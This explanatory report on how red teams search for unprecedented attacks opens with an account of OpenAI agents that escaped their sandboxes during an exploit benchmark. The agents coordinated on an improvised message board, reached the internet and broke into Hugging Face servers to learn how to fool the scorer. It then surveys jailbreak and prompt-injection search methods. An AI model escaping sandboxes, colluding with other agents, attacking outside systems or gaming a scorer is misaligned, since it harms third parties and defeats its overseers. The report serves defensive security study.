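The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models run with. It relied on sandboxes to keep each agent away from the internet and the other agents, but the agents could fetch software through a shared internal service.

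On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave one another messages in that service and to reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used unreported flaws, and passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online, to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and copy private code and data.

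Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a 19 July alarm about activity inside its own network led its staff to discover its connection to the break-in a day later. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found a more specific aim in the agents' written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers early on and passed.

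METR's figures are estimates. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI also set the date range they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the range as 7 to 13 July. METR says it formally began on 26 June, though almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. The evidence about events before 7 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

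### The signs in May, June and early July

Agents had done much of this before. On 8 May, during a training run, one agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the same internal service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Others soon found the note and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

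On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation, recognised that agents were using the service as an improvised message board, and advised that the run could continue. The officer who received the radar report at Pearl Harbor also decided that it needed no response.

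The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff found the intrusion, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. The managers who handled the crash had not grasped what the first board meant. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers described the earlier breach publicly in August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signs should have triggered a faster response.

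Whether the break-in was unprecedented depends on which record the testers used. A public catalogue of attacks by people would not have included a group of AI agents conspiring to beat a test. By the end of June, however, testers using OpenAI's own logs would have found the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the internal service, though not yet an attack on an outside company's servers. Prevalence weighting might have worked fairly well here if anyone had treated these events as attacks and counted them.

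### Which parts could anyone have foreseen?

Cheating was the easiest part to foresee. OpenAI itself says that researchers have spent a decade studying "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, cyberwarrior76 reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models and that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The institute published these figures only days before OpenAI's announcement, too late to prevent anything, but they suggest that the tendency was general.

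The test also gave agents unusually strong reasons to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more time to work were more likely to join the board, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time than its customers can buy.

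The escape was foreseeable too. OpenAI's 2025 framework had warned about a model that could act alone for long periods and get past its sandbox. The company reports that it had tested and validated this sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws in the software-fetching service. Because the sandbox was made of software and OpenAI was testing the models inside it for their skill at breaking software, its designers had good reason to assume that the agents might find flaws the testers had missed.

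OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination was new but may not be rare. Researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes a report that another company's agents did the same. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

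### The coordination that OpenAI didn't expect

OpenAI's list of what went wrong with its security begins with "unexpected coordination" between separate evaluation runs. METR reports that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. According to METR, other agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But METR can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

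Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

OpenAI had some reason to expect this as well. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. Its training records from before July contained evidence of agents improvising their own channels, but its researchers didn't look for it until afterwards. The more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, became sharply more common as one training run went on.

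Running many agents made the behaviour more likely to start. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board on its own. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%, and the others then only need to find the board. A tester who watched a hundred agents one at a time would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them set one up.

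People also tend to dismiss such scenarios because, as Schelling said, the unfamiliar looks improbable. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls sceptics who used to say that AI would become dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means.

### More than speed and scale?

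In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers judged that AI mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster and at larger scale. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view. The AI agents found stolen or exposed passwords, exploited software flaws, gained higher privileges and moved from one machine to the next, as human intruders have done for decades. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" of such intrusions and that standard precautions, such as giving each program as little access as possible, remain vital.

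But the attacker was new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and it tells defenders to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs constant human direction. A human team only has time to follow some leads. Hundreds of agents can follow many at once and share what they find, so flaws that look minor when a tester examines them separately may together let the agents break in.

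### Had any test covered it?

As far as OpenAI's account shows, no earlier test had examined what its agents would do if they could reach one another without permission. The company had tested the sandbox and was measuring the agents' skill, and it treated their isolation from each other as part of the set-up. It had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them during these evaluations.

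OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. As with other defences tested against a known attack, the result may not carry over to the next attack.

After the break-in, OpenAI wrote a test based on it. The test gives a model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and places tempting targets nearby, to see whether it attacks those instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used the incident in preparing Astra, so the test mostly shows that Astra avoids a known kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's description of the test also doesn't mention other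 agents, though in July messages from other agents had persuaded many agents to join in.

Testing the finished product would not have been enough. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A red team that tested only under customer conditions might have concluded that the danger was negligible. A realistic test of these agents, which were never intended for customers, would have had to reproduce a long evaluation with impossible tasks, few safeguards and thousands of other agents on the same network.

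A test could have been useful without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. In May, a tester could have left a note in the shared service, written as if by another agent, asking for help with cheating, and then watched what the next few hundred agents did. After 12 May, real agents were leaving such notes.

### What human attackers might do next

OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to build groups of agents deliberately, and thinks companies should treat this as a credible near-term threat. It bases this forecast on an accident, and the July agents had advantages that most attackers lack. They started inside a leading AI company's network, ran on a model it had never released, and used a great deal of its computing power. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon.

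Existing misuse gives some support to this forecast. Meserole reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at several stages of their operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals have sold ransomware written with AI. He expects small water companies, hospitals and local governments to become more attractive targets, because attackers who once thought they weren't worth the effort will be able to automate more of the work.

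The capability forecasts give a rough date by which an attack by a swarm of agents becomes possible, and the Cybench result suggests preparing for it at least eight months earlier. None of the forecasts can show whether attackers will change their methods. A gang that earns enough from phishing may have no reason to run a swarm, even when it can afford one.

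## How can a red team search for attacks nobody has recorded?

A red team can use forecasts to estimate when models will have some ability, but somebody still has to think of the attack. The team can look for ideas by starting from the harm it wants to prevent or from what a model can do, by running an automatic search, or by bringing in more people. All of these methods turn up attacks that look new, but many of them are variants of old attacks.

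### Working backwards from the harm

A red team can first list the harms that must not happen to a system, then ask what would have to be true just before each one. This list is usually much shorter than the list of ways those harms could happen, and it changes more slowly.

An attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, puts the harm at the top and its possible causes on branches below. For a public library with an AI assistant that answers members' questions, renews their loans and emails them reminders, the harm could be that somebody else learns what a member has borrowed. That person could hear it from the staff, get into the member's account, or get it from the assistant.

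The assistant can reveal a member's record only if it looks up the record and puts the contents in a message that the wrong person reads. The second step might happen because somebody pretends to be the member, two members share a name, a family shares an email address, or the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a book review to send records to a stranger. The library's incident log probably contains a few cases of impersonation, but the testers can find the other causes without any log.

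System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers developed to study accidents in complex systems, focuses on decisions. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, then asks how each command could lead to harm. Somebody might give the command when they shouldn't, fail to give it when they should, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late.

In the library, "send a reminder" is one such command. The assistant might send it too soon, before anyone has confirmed a change of address. If the member mistyped the new address, a stranger receives the list of titles. An attacker could cause the same failure by requesting a false change the night before the weekly reminders go out. The library can prevent both by leaving titles out of reminders until the member confirms the address.

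*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system. The analysis identified causes of harm that a less structured one might miss, and Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of capability thresholds and model tests. This is evidence that STPA lengthens the list of possible causes, but it doesn't show how many of the extra causes an attacker could exploit.

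Both methods depend on the diagram. If the library leaves out of the diagram an outside company that copies its records every night, it won't find attacks through that company. Teams also commonly estimate how likely each branch is and drop the least likely. If they base those estimates on past incidents, they bring back the bias toward past attacks.

The branches multiply quickly, so it helps to automate the work. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mostly at Google, that looks for prompt injections by starting from the possible consequences. It first reads an AI agent's specification and lists the tools that can change something or reveal private data. Then it traces paths to those tools from places where an outsider could plant text, such as a calendar entry. A component called Explore proposes tests of untried paths, and another called Exploit follows up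 the promising ones. An attack counts only if the harmful action happens and the record links it to the planted text.

About half of ASPIRE's attacks succeeded, its tests reached 98.4% of the agents' tools, and each vulnerability cost at most $2 to find. ASPIRE defines a vulnerability as a combination of consequence, method and place, so it is well suited to finding new combinations. Some of the methods come from a list of common manipulation tactics, and the system makes up others for the particular agent.

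### Working forwards from what a model can do

A team can also start with a model's abilities. It can ask what the model can now do that few people could do before, or that people could do only slowly, and then who would want to use that ability and how.

Suppose the library publishes book reviews under pen names, and a new model is good at recognising people by their writing style. Specialists have long compared texts this way, but usually for a handful of suspects. The model could compare every review with everything the town's residents have posted online. A marketing firm or a jealous former partner could then find out what somebody reads without breaking into the library's computers. The attack tree had no branch for this, because every branch involved getting the information from the library's private records.

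Microsoft's testers reasoned this way when they built their automated telephone scammer. Anthropic did something similar with cryptography. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found programmers' mistakes in cryptographic software, so researchers asked whether it could also find flaws in the underlying mathematics.

A list of abilities goes out of date quickly, though. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), models went in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A team listing abilities in mid-2025 would reasonably have left out codebreaking, so teams need to redo the list for each new model.

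### Filling a grid of attacks

Quality-diversity search keeps an automatic attacker from settling on one trick that works. It stores the best example of each kind of attack instead of the best examples overall.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used it to find jailbreaks. They set up an archive, a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search then repeats four steps:

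1. **Selection.** The program picks a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. **Mutation.** A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell's harm and style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. **Judging.** The target model answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell.
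4. **Replacement.** The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two Llama models, and 98% worked against two others. Moving prompts between cells helped, because a trick that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike.

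They also trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. The success rate on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The new search used the same grid but found prompts that training on the old ones had not prepared the model for, which is good evidence that the method finds fresh variants.

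The program is much less able to find a new class of attack. Each cell pairs one harm with one style, and the researchers choose both lists before the search starts. An eleventh style would add ten cells, but the program can't add it. The mutating model is always instructed to use one of the ten listed styles and given examples that people wrote for that style. If a prompt requested as role play happened to use a new mechanism, the program would still store it under role play, because it labels prompts by the style it requested. A more effective role-play prompt could later overwrite it.

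A full grid can make a search look broader than it is. In a version for cybersecurity, an automatic scorer judged every cell a success for all four target models, while human experts put the success rate at 80% to 94%. But one side of the grid listed ten tactics from MITRE's catalogue of past attacks. The other divided prompts into ten ranges of length, and prompt length is almost no guide to how an attack works.

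*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) improved the search by training several specialised attackers instead of rewriting individual prompts. The system covered about 28% more of its grid than earlier methods for training attackers did. The grid combined 14 categories of harm from an existing safety filter with an extended version of Rainbow Teaming's list of styles, so it had the same limit.

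### Rewarding attacks for being different

A search doesn't have to use a grid. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model make up many different goals for an attacker, then trained a second model to achieve them. That model made several attempts at each goal. After the first attempt, its reward was

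success × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for a failed attack by making it unusual. The researchers measured difference by turning each attack into a list of numbers, removing the part that reflected its goal, and comparing what remained with the most similar earlier attempt. They needed the brevity term because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look original by adding arbitrary text.

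The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. A higher diversity score means that the attacks differed more in style.

| How the attacker learned | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success | 96% | 0.05 |
| Earlier "curiosity" method | 69% | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method's attacks were somewhat less successful but much more varied. But the scores measure how different the texts are, and two different texts can work in the same way. The curiosity method's attacks seemed diverse by these measures, yet Beutel and colleagues found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". The novelty score in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* has a similar weakness, because an attack can be far from known attacks and still use a known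 mechanism.

*TreeTeaming* (2026) tests models that read both images and text. It keeps a tree of known attack strategies, recording the principle behind each, how often it succeeds and how it usually fails. A language model reads the tree and proposes a strategy that is "conceptually distinct" from all of them, so the list of strategies can grow during the search, unlike Rainbow Teaming's. Whether the additions are new classes of attack depends on how well the language model can recognise a new class.

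### A map that doesn't start from past attacks

Researchers can also choose better categories of attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, point out that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens, so nobody can try them all, and that a search which makes small changes to known attacks stays close to them. They instead base the categories in PIAtlas, their catalogue of prompt injections, on the steps a model must complete before it obeys a piece of text: reading it, working out where it came from, recognising it as an instruction, weighing the reasons for complying, judging the situation and choosing a form of reply. An attacker can interfere with each step, so the catalogue has six classes, which contain 34 techniques.

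Damianakis and Psounis then compared the catalogue with public collections of attacks. The usual benchmarks for AI agents covered only two to four of the six classes. A team could have noticed the missing classes from the catalogue alone, even if no attack of those kinds had ever occurred. They treat the catalogue's coverage as a hypothesis that a new attack could refute, and don't claim that six is the final number.

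*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attack program that writes an injection for every entry in the catalogue and reworks the ones that fail. The paper tests the program in two ways against one open model, with up to 529 attempts at each scenario. When the program started from a well-known attack and tried to improve it, it succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios but used only 20 of the 34 techniques, and about 99% of its successes kept a technique from the original attack. When it worked through the catalogue instead, it succeeded in 42.9% of the scenarios and used 31 techniques. Three rival programs, all designed to succeed as often as possible, used at most 22.

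This is one of the most direct measurements of what a team loses by starting from a known attack. Such a team breaks the target more often but finds fewer of its weaknesses. *AutoPI* also cites a similar result for ASPIRE. Exploit alone succeeded in 45.5% of attacks and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while Explore alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

Training a model on the results of a narrow search can even make it more vulnerable to new attacks. In another experiment that *AutoPI* cites, researchers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

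The 31 techniques were new to the benchmarks, but the catalogue already listed all of them. The total of 34 will increase as researchers identify more.

### Attackers that train against defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is an attacking model that learns without a list of techniques, by playing against other models while they learn to resist it. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack works, and the defender earns one when it resists and still finishes its task. Once the defenders have learned to resist a trick, the attacker has to find another. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the equivalent training of its recent main models.

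In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others.

Early in training, GPT-Red told its targets to ignore their instructions. Later it learned to write text that looks like the target's private reasoning, which the target mistakes for its own thoughts. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, although another group discovered it at about the same time. It appeared only after simpler attacks, which suggests that the defenders had learned to resist those but were still vulnerable to this one. If so, tests of the simpler attacks would have missed it, and it counts as new for a red team's purposes. Someone using broader categories could still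 group it with older attacks that disguise a text's source.

An automatic search can find a mechanism that nobody gave it, but OpenAI still decided what kind of attack GPT-Red would search for. GPT-Red gets a goal and may change one tool's response or a few unimportant files. Under those rules, it could not have discovered that hundreds of agents might set up a message board and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did the same month. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover.

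### Bringing in more people

Public contests attract people with different habits and knowledge. Gray Swan has run 19 of them since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. It uses the results to build its own tests.

These figures reflect a great deal of effort, but they don't measure how many new kinds of attack it produced. In the November 2026 contest, 1,179 people succeeded at least once, for a total of 157,308 successes, or an average of 133 each. It seems unlikely that many of them had 133 different ideas.

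Better evidence comes from an earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, in which people tried to get past the live defences of an AI email assistant. Damianakis and Psounis found that the contestants favoured disguised sources, obscured text and social pressure, mechanisms that the usual benchmarks neglect. Their attacks still fitted into the six classes, however.

A bounty runs continuously. The owner of a system pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report and lets them decide where to look. As with a contest, the rules limit what people find. If the library offered a bounty only for tricking its assistant, nobody would earn anything for matching pen names to members. An owner who wants to find new classes of attack can pay extra for the first example of each. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind applies the same principle to the automated red team for its Gemini 4 models, rewarding the red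 team for new techniques rather than new wordings.

Outside experts are most useful when they know something that the in-house team doesn't. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts to help identify emerging risks. A regional expert might recognise a fraud that has already been used locally but that Microsoft's own testers have never heard of or recorded.

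### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic reported the clearest case so far of a strong model finding an attack that experts had missed. The attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can check who sent them, meant to be secure even against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of public review and reached the third round of a US government competition to choose new standards.

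HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and disguises it. An attacker has to recognise the original shape. Earlier researchers had proved that certain symmetries would make an attack possible if anyone could find them efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could use.

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack nobody had recorded. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but a second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The one researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about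 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and the designers could restore the security by doubling the size of the keys. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so they withdrew it from the competition before anyone was using it.

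### How far the HAWK result generalises

The attack was a smaller advance than this account may suggest. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The attack needed only a more thorough use of well-known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, a post on a cryptography blog (2026).

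HAWK is therefore an example of a new combination of known ideas. Such combinations are still valuable to a red team, because reviewers had two years to find this one and did not. HAWK is much weaker evidence that a model could invent a mechanism unrelated to anything in the literature.

Cryptography also suits this kind of search unusually well. HAWK's designers had published a complete description, so the model could study the whole system. It could test its ideas on a computer without harming anyone. Anybody can check the result by running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key.

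Checking was much harder for Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to carry out, so nobody could test it by running it. Mythos developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A red team that uses a model to suggest attacks on a hospital's procedures or a power grid would have the same difficulty, since it can't carry out most of them.

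Besides its success against HAWK, Mythos found practical attacks on weakened forms of two other ciphers and smaller improvements against several more. But Anthropic chose to present its strongest results and doesn't say how many searches found nothing. The $100,000 is the cost of one successful search, so a team can't use it to work out how many new attacks a given budget would produce.

The AES work also shows that a model can have the same biases as people about where to look. Mythos at first dismissed the problem, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find" because AES was the most studied cipher in existence, and later it tried to switch to an easier target. The researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. A team that asked once and accepted the answer would have recorded that the model couldn't find anything new.

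## How much effort should go to attacks without precedent?

A red team can search for new attacks for weeks and find nothing, so it has to decide how much of its time to spend searching. The right amount depends on how likely a new attack is, how much damage it would do and how easily testers could find it. Teams rarely know any of these, but several rules work with rough guesses.

### Weighting by expected loss

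A team can weight each attack class by its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, instead of by how often it has occurred. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits the companies that sign it to estimating the probability and severity of each serious risk they identify, though they may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

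Severity can change a ranking a great deal. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that lists the ten most critical security risks for web applications, collected test results from more than 2.8 million applications. Supply chain failures, in which attackers get in through code or tools that the developers took from somebody else, had the fewest occurrences of any category, but OWASP ranked them third. They had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact, and practitioners overwhelmingly voted them a top concern.

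This rule's weakness is that somebody has to guess the damage from an attack that has never happened. A tester who wants to work on an exotic attack can move it to the top of the list by adding a zero to that guess. The rule also gives no time to classes of attack that nobody has listed, and it can send testers to a high-damage class where they have little chance of finding anything.

### Reserving a share for open-ended search

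A team can instead set aside a fixed part of its budget for attacks outside its usual list. OWASP similarly fills eight of the ten places on its list from test data and two from a survey of practitioners, because it can take years to turn a newly discovered weakness into a test that runs at scale. Logging and alerting failures made the list through the survey, and OWASP expects the data to always understate them.

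But practitioners mostly vote for dangers they have already met, so the survey helps more with recent attacks than with unprecedented ones. The Commission's code goes further by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't say how much. *Safety Security Framework* also includes open-ended red teaming without giving it a fixed share of effort. The EU's rules for testing banks allow at most one invented scenario, whereas reserving a share of effort for unprecedented attacks would set a minimum instead of a maximum.

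A team can start using this rule without any estimates, and it soon gets one that the expected-loss rule lacks, the rate at which open-ended search finds weaknesses. Suppose the team spends 80 days on known attacks and finds 40 weaknesses, then spends 20 days on open-ended search and finds two that its usual tests would have missed. It has found 0.5 a day by testing known attacks and 0.1 a day by open-ended search. Two findings are too few for a reliable rate, but after several rounds the team should be able to tell whether its search is slow or nearly hopeless, and adjust the share of time it spends searching.

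Time reserved for attacks without precedent is easy to waste. A team can look productive by rewording a known jailbreak a hundred times, so it should count only findings that its existing tests would have missed. Managers may also cut this time first when a deadline approaches, since nobody can promise that it will produce results.

### Testing every class briefly first

Another rule is to test every known class of attack lightly before testing any class in depth. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes one way to keep the first pass short. The researchers grouped similar jailbreaks, measured how well the jailbreaks in each group worked, and chose effective ones to represent the group. The Commission's code has a similar sequence for whole models. Companies run light tests at set points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and test more broadly or deeply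 if the results warrant it.

The team needs a good list of classes, and it must not conclude too much from a short test. If a kind of attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, 20 attempts will all fail about two thirds of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 150 independent attempts. A program can make that many in minutes, but a tester who has to phone a help desk can't. After a short test with no successes, the team should record the class as barely tested. Testing one representative jailbreak from a group can also mislead, because a defence that stops it may not stop the others.

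### Changing the weights when a model gains an ability

A team can also reweight its red teaming whenever a model gains a new ability, before anyone has misused it. Under the Commission's code, a company reassesses its safety framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if the model's abilities have changed materially or are likely to. Serious near misses can also require a reassessment. The message boards that OpenAI's agents set up in May and June 2026 would arguably have counted if anyone had recognised them as near misses. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to judge the possible harms.

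For this to work quickly, the team needs to list in advance the attacks that each new ability would make possible. If a model becomes good at finding flaws in browsers, for example, the testers can shift time to testing sandbox escapes that same week. The rule fails if capability tests understate what the model can do. It also fails if a company watches only its own models while attackers use somebody else's, or if a group of agents can do what none of them can do alone.

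A team can combine these rules. With 100 days, it might spend 25 on a brief pass through every class, keep 15 for open-ended search, and allocate the other 60 according to expected loss. It would then revise the plan when a model gains an important ability. These numbers are only illustrative, and a team could choose better ones if it knew how much its current tests miss.

### How a team can measure its own blindness

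A team can estimate this by testing its methods on the past:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 1 January 2025, and collect the attacks that were known by then.
2. Build a test suite from those attacks alone.
3. Run the suite on a copy of the system as it was at the time, and repair everything it exposes.
4. Try the attacks that people discovered after the cut-off on the repaired copy. The suite missed any that succeed.
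5. Sort the misses by class and likely damage, then repeat the exercise with other dates.

If six of 40 later attacks succeed, the suite missed 15% of them. But if those six could do 60% of the damage that all 40 could do, the 60% matters more than the 15%.

People who build an "old" suite today know which attacks came next, so it is better to use one that the team ran at the time. If an AI model helps build the suite, its training data may also include those later attacks if it runs past the cut-off. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of related problems with dated coding tests: an AI company may have had private access to material before it became public, and later models can train on the test questions once somebody releases them. A team therefore has to keep collecting newer attacks.

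Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained it on prompts from one month of 2023 and tested it on prompts from the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

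That decline is mild, but the later attacks resembled the earlier ones. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website, and the researchers sampled those templates by popularity. They left out attacks written by algorithms and attacks spread over several messages, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector. Piet and colleagues expect weekly retraining to fail against a completely new technique.

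A team can make the test harder by removing whole classes of attack instead of splitting only by date. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this with programs that look for attacks in records of network traffic. He had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, but when he held out six families of attack, one at a time, to check the stand-ins, he found that they weren't realistic. The table shows the share of attack traffic that each detector caught when its threshold allowed about 1% false alarms.

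| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks (worst case) | Families missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The first two detectors combine many decision trees, and the others are neural networks. XGBoost resisted altered attacks as well as Random Forest did but caught only about half as much of the unseen traffic. A buyer who compared the two only on altered attacks would have had no reason to choose Random Forest.

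Even a held-out attack family may closely resemble attacks in the training data. All four detectors caught every unseen attack that floods a target from many machines, probably because they had trained on similar floods from single machines. Chance also affected the results. In two runs, Random Forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a machine, but in the other three it caught about 25%. The runs differed only in their random choices, including which traffic went into training, so a team that holds out a class should repeat the test several times.

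Neither method can score a suite on attacks that nobody has noticed yet. If AI models gain abilities faster than they did during the test period, the suite may also miss more attacks than it did then.

### Schneier's case against movie plots

Even when a team measures a large blind spot, imagining many more attacks can go badly. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) criticised American officials for preparing against detailed scenarios, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. Such a defence works only if the planners guess correctly, because terrorists can bomb a bus if the subway is protected.

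*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) extends the argument to people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. They consider the dangers of a decision but not its benefits, expect the other side to prove that a disaster is impossible, and treat their own ignorance as a reason to act. Their reasoning can also support either side of almost any decision. For instance, one person could oppose releasing a powerful AI model because criminals might use it to attack hospitals, while another could demand its release because hospitals need it to find flaws in their own systems.

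Asking people for more ideas can make their judgement worse. *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (Schneier, 2009) explains that people name the significant threats first and the far-fetched ones only when pressed. They then overestimate the far-fetched threats because the last ideas are the easiest to recall. After a long brainstorming session, a red team could ask somebody who wasn't in the room to rank the ideas.

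### Clarke's case for thinking about what is possible

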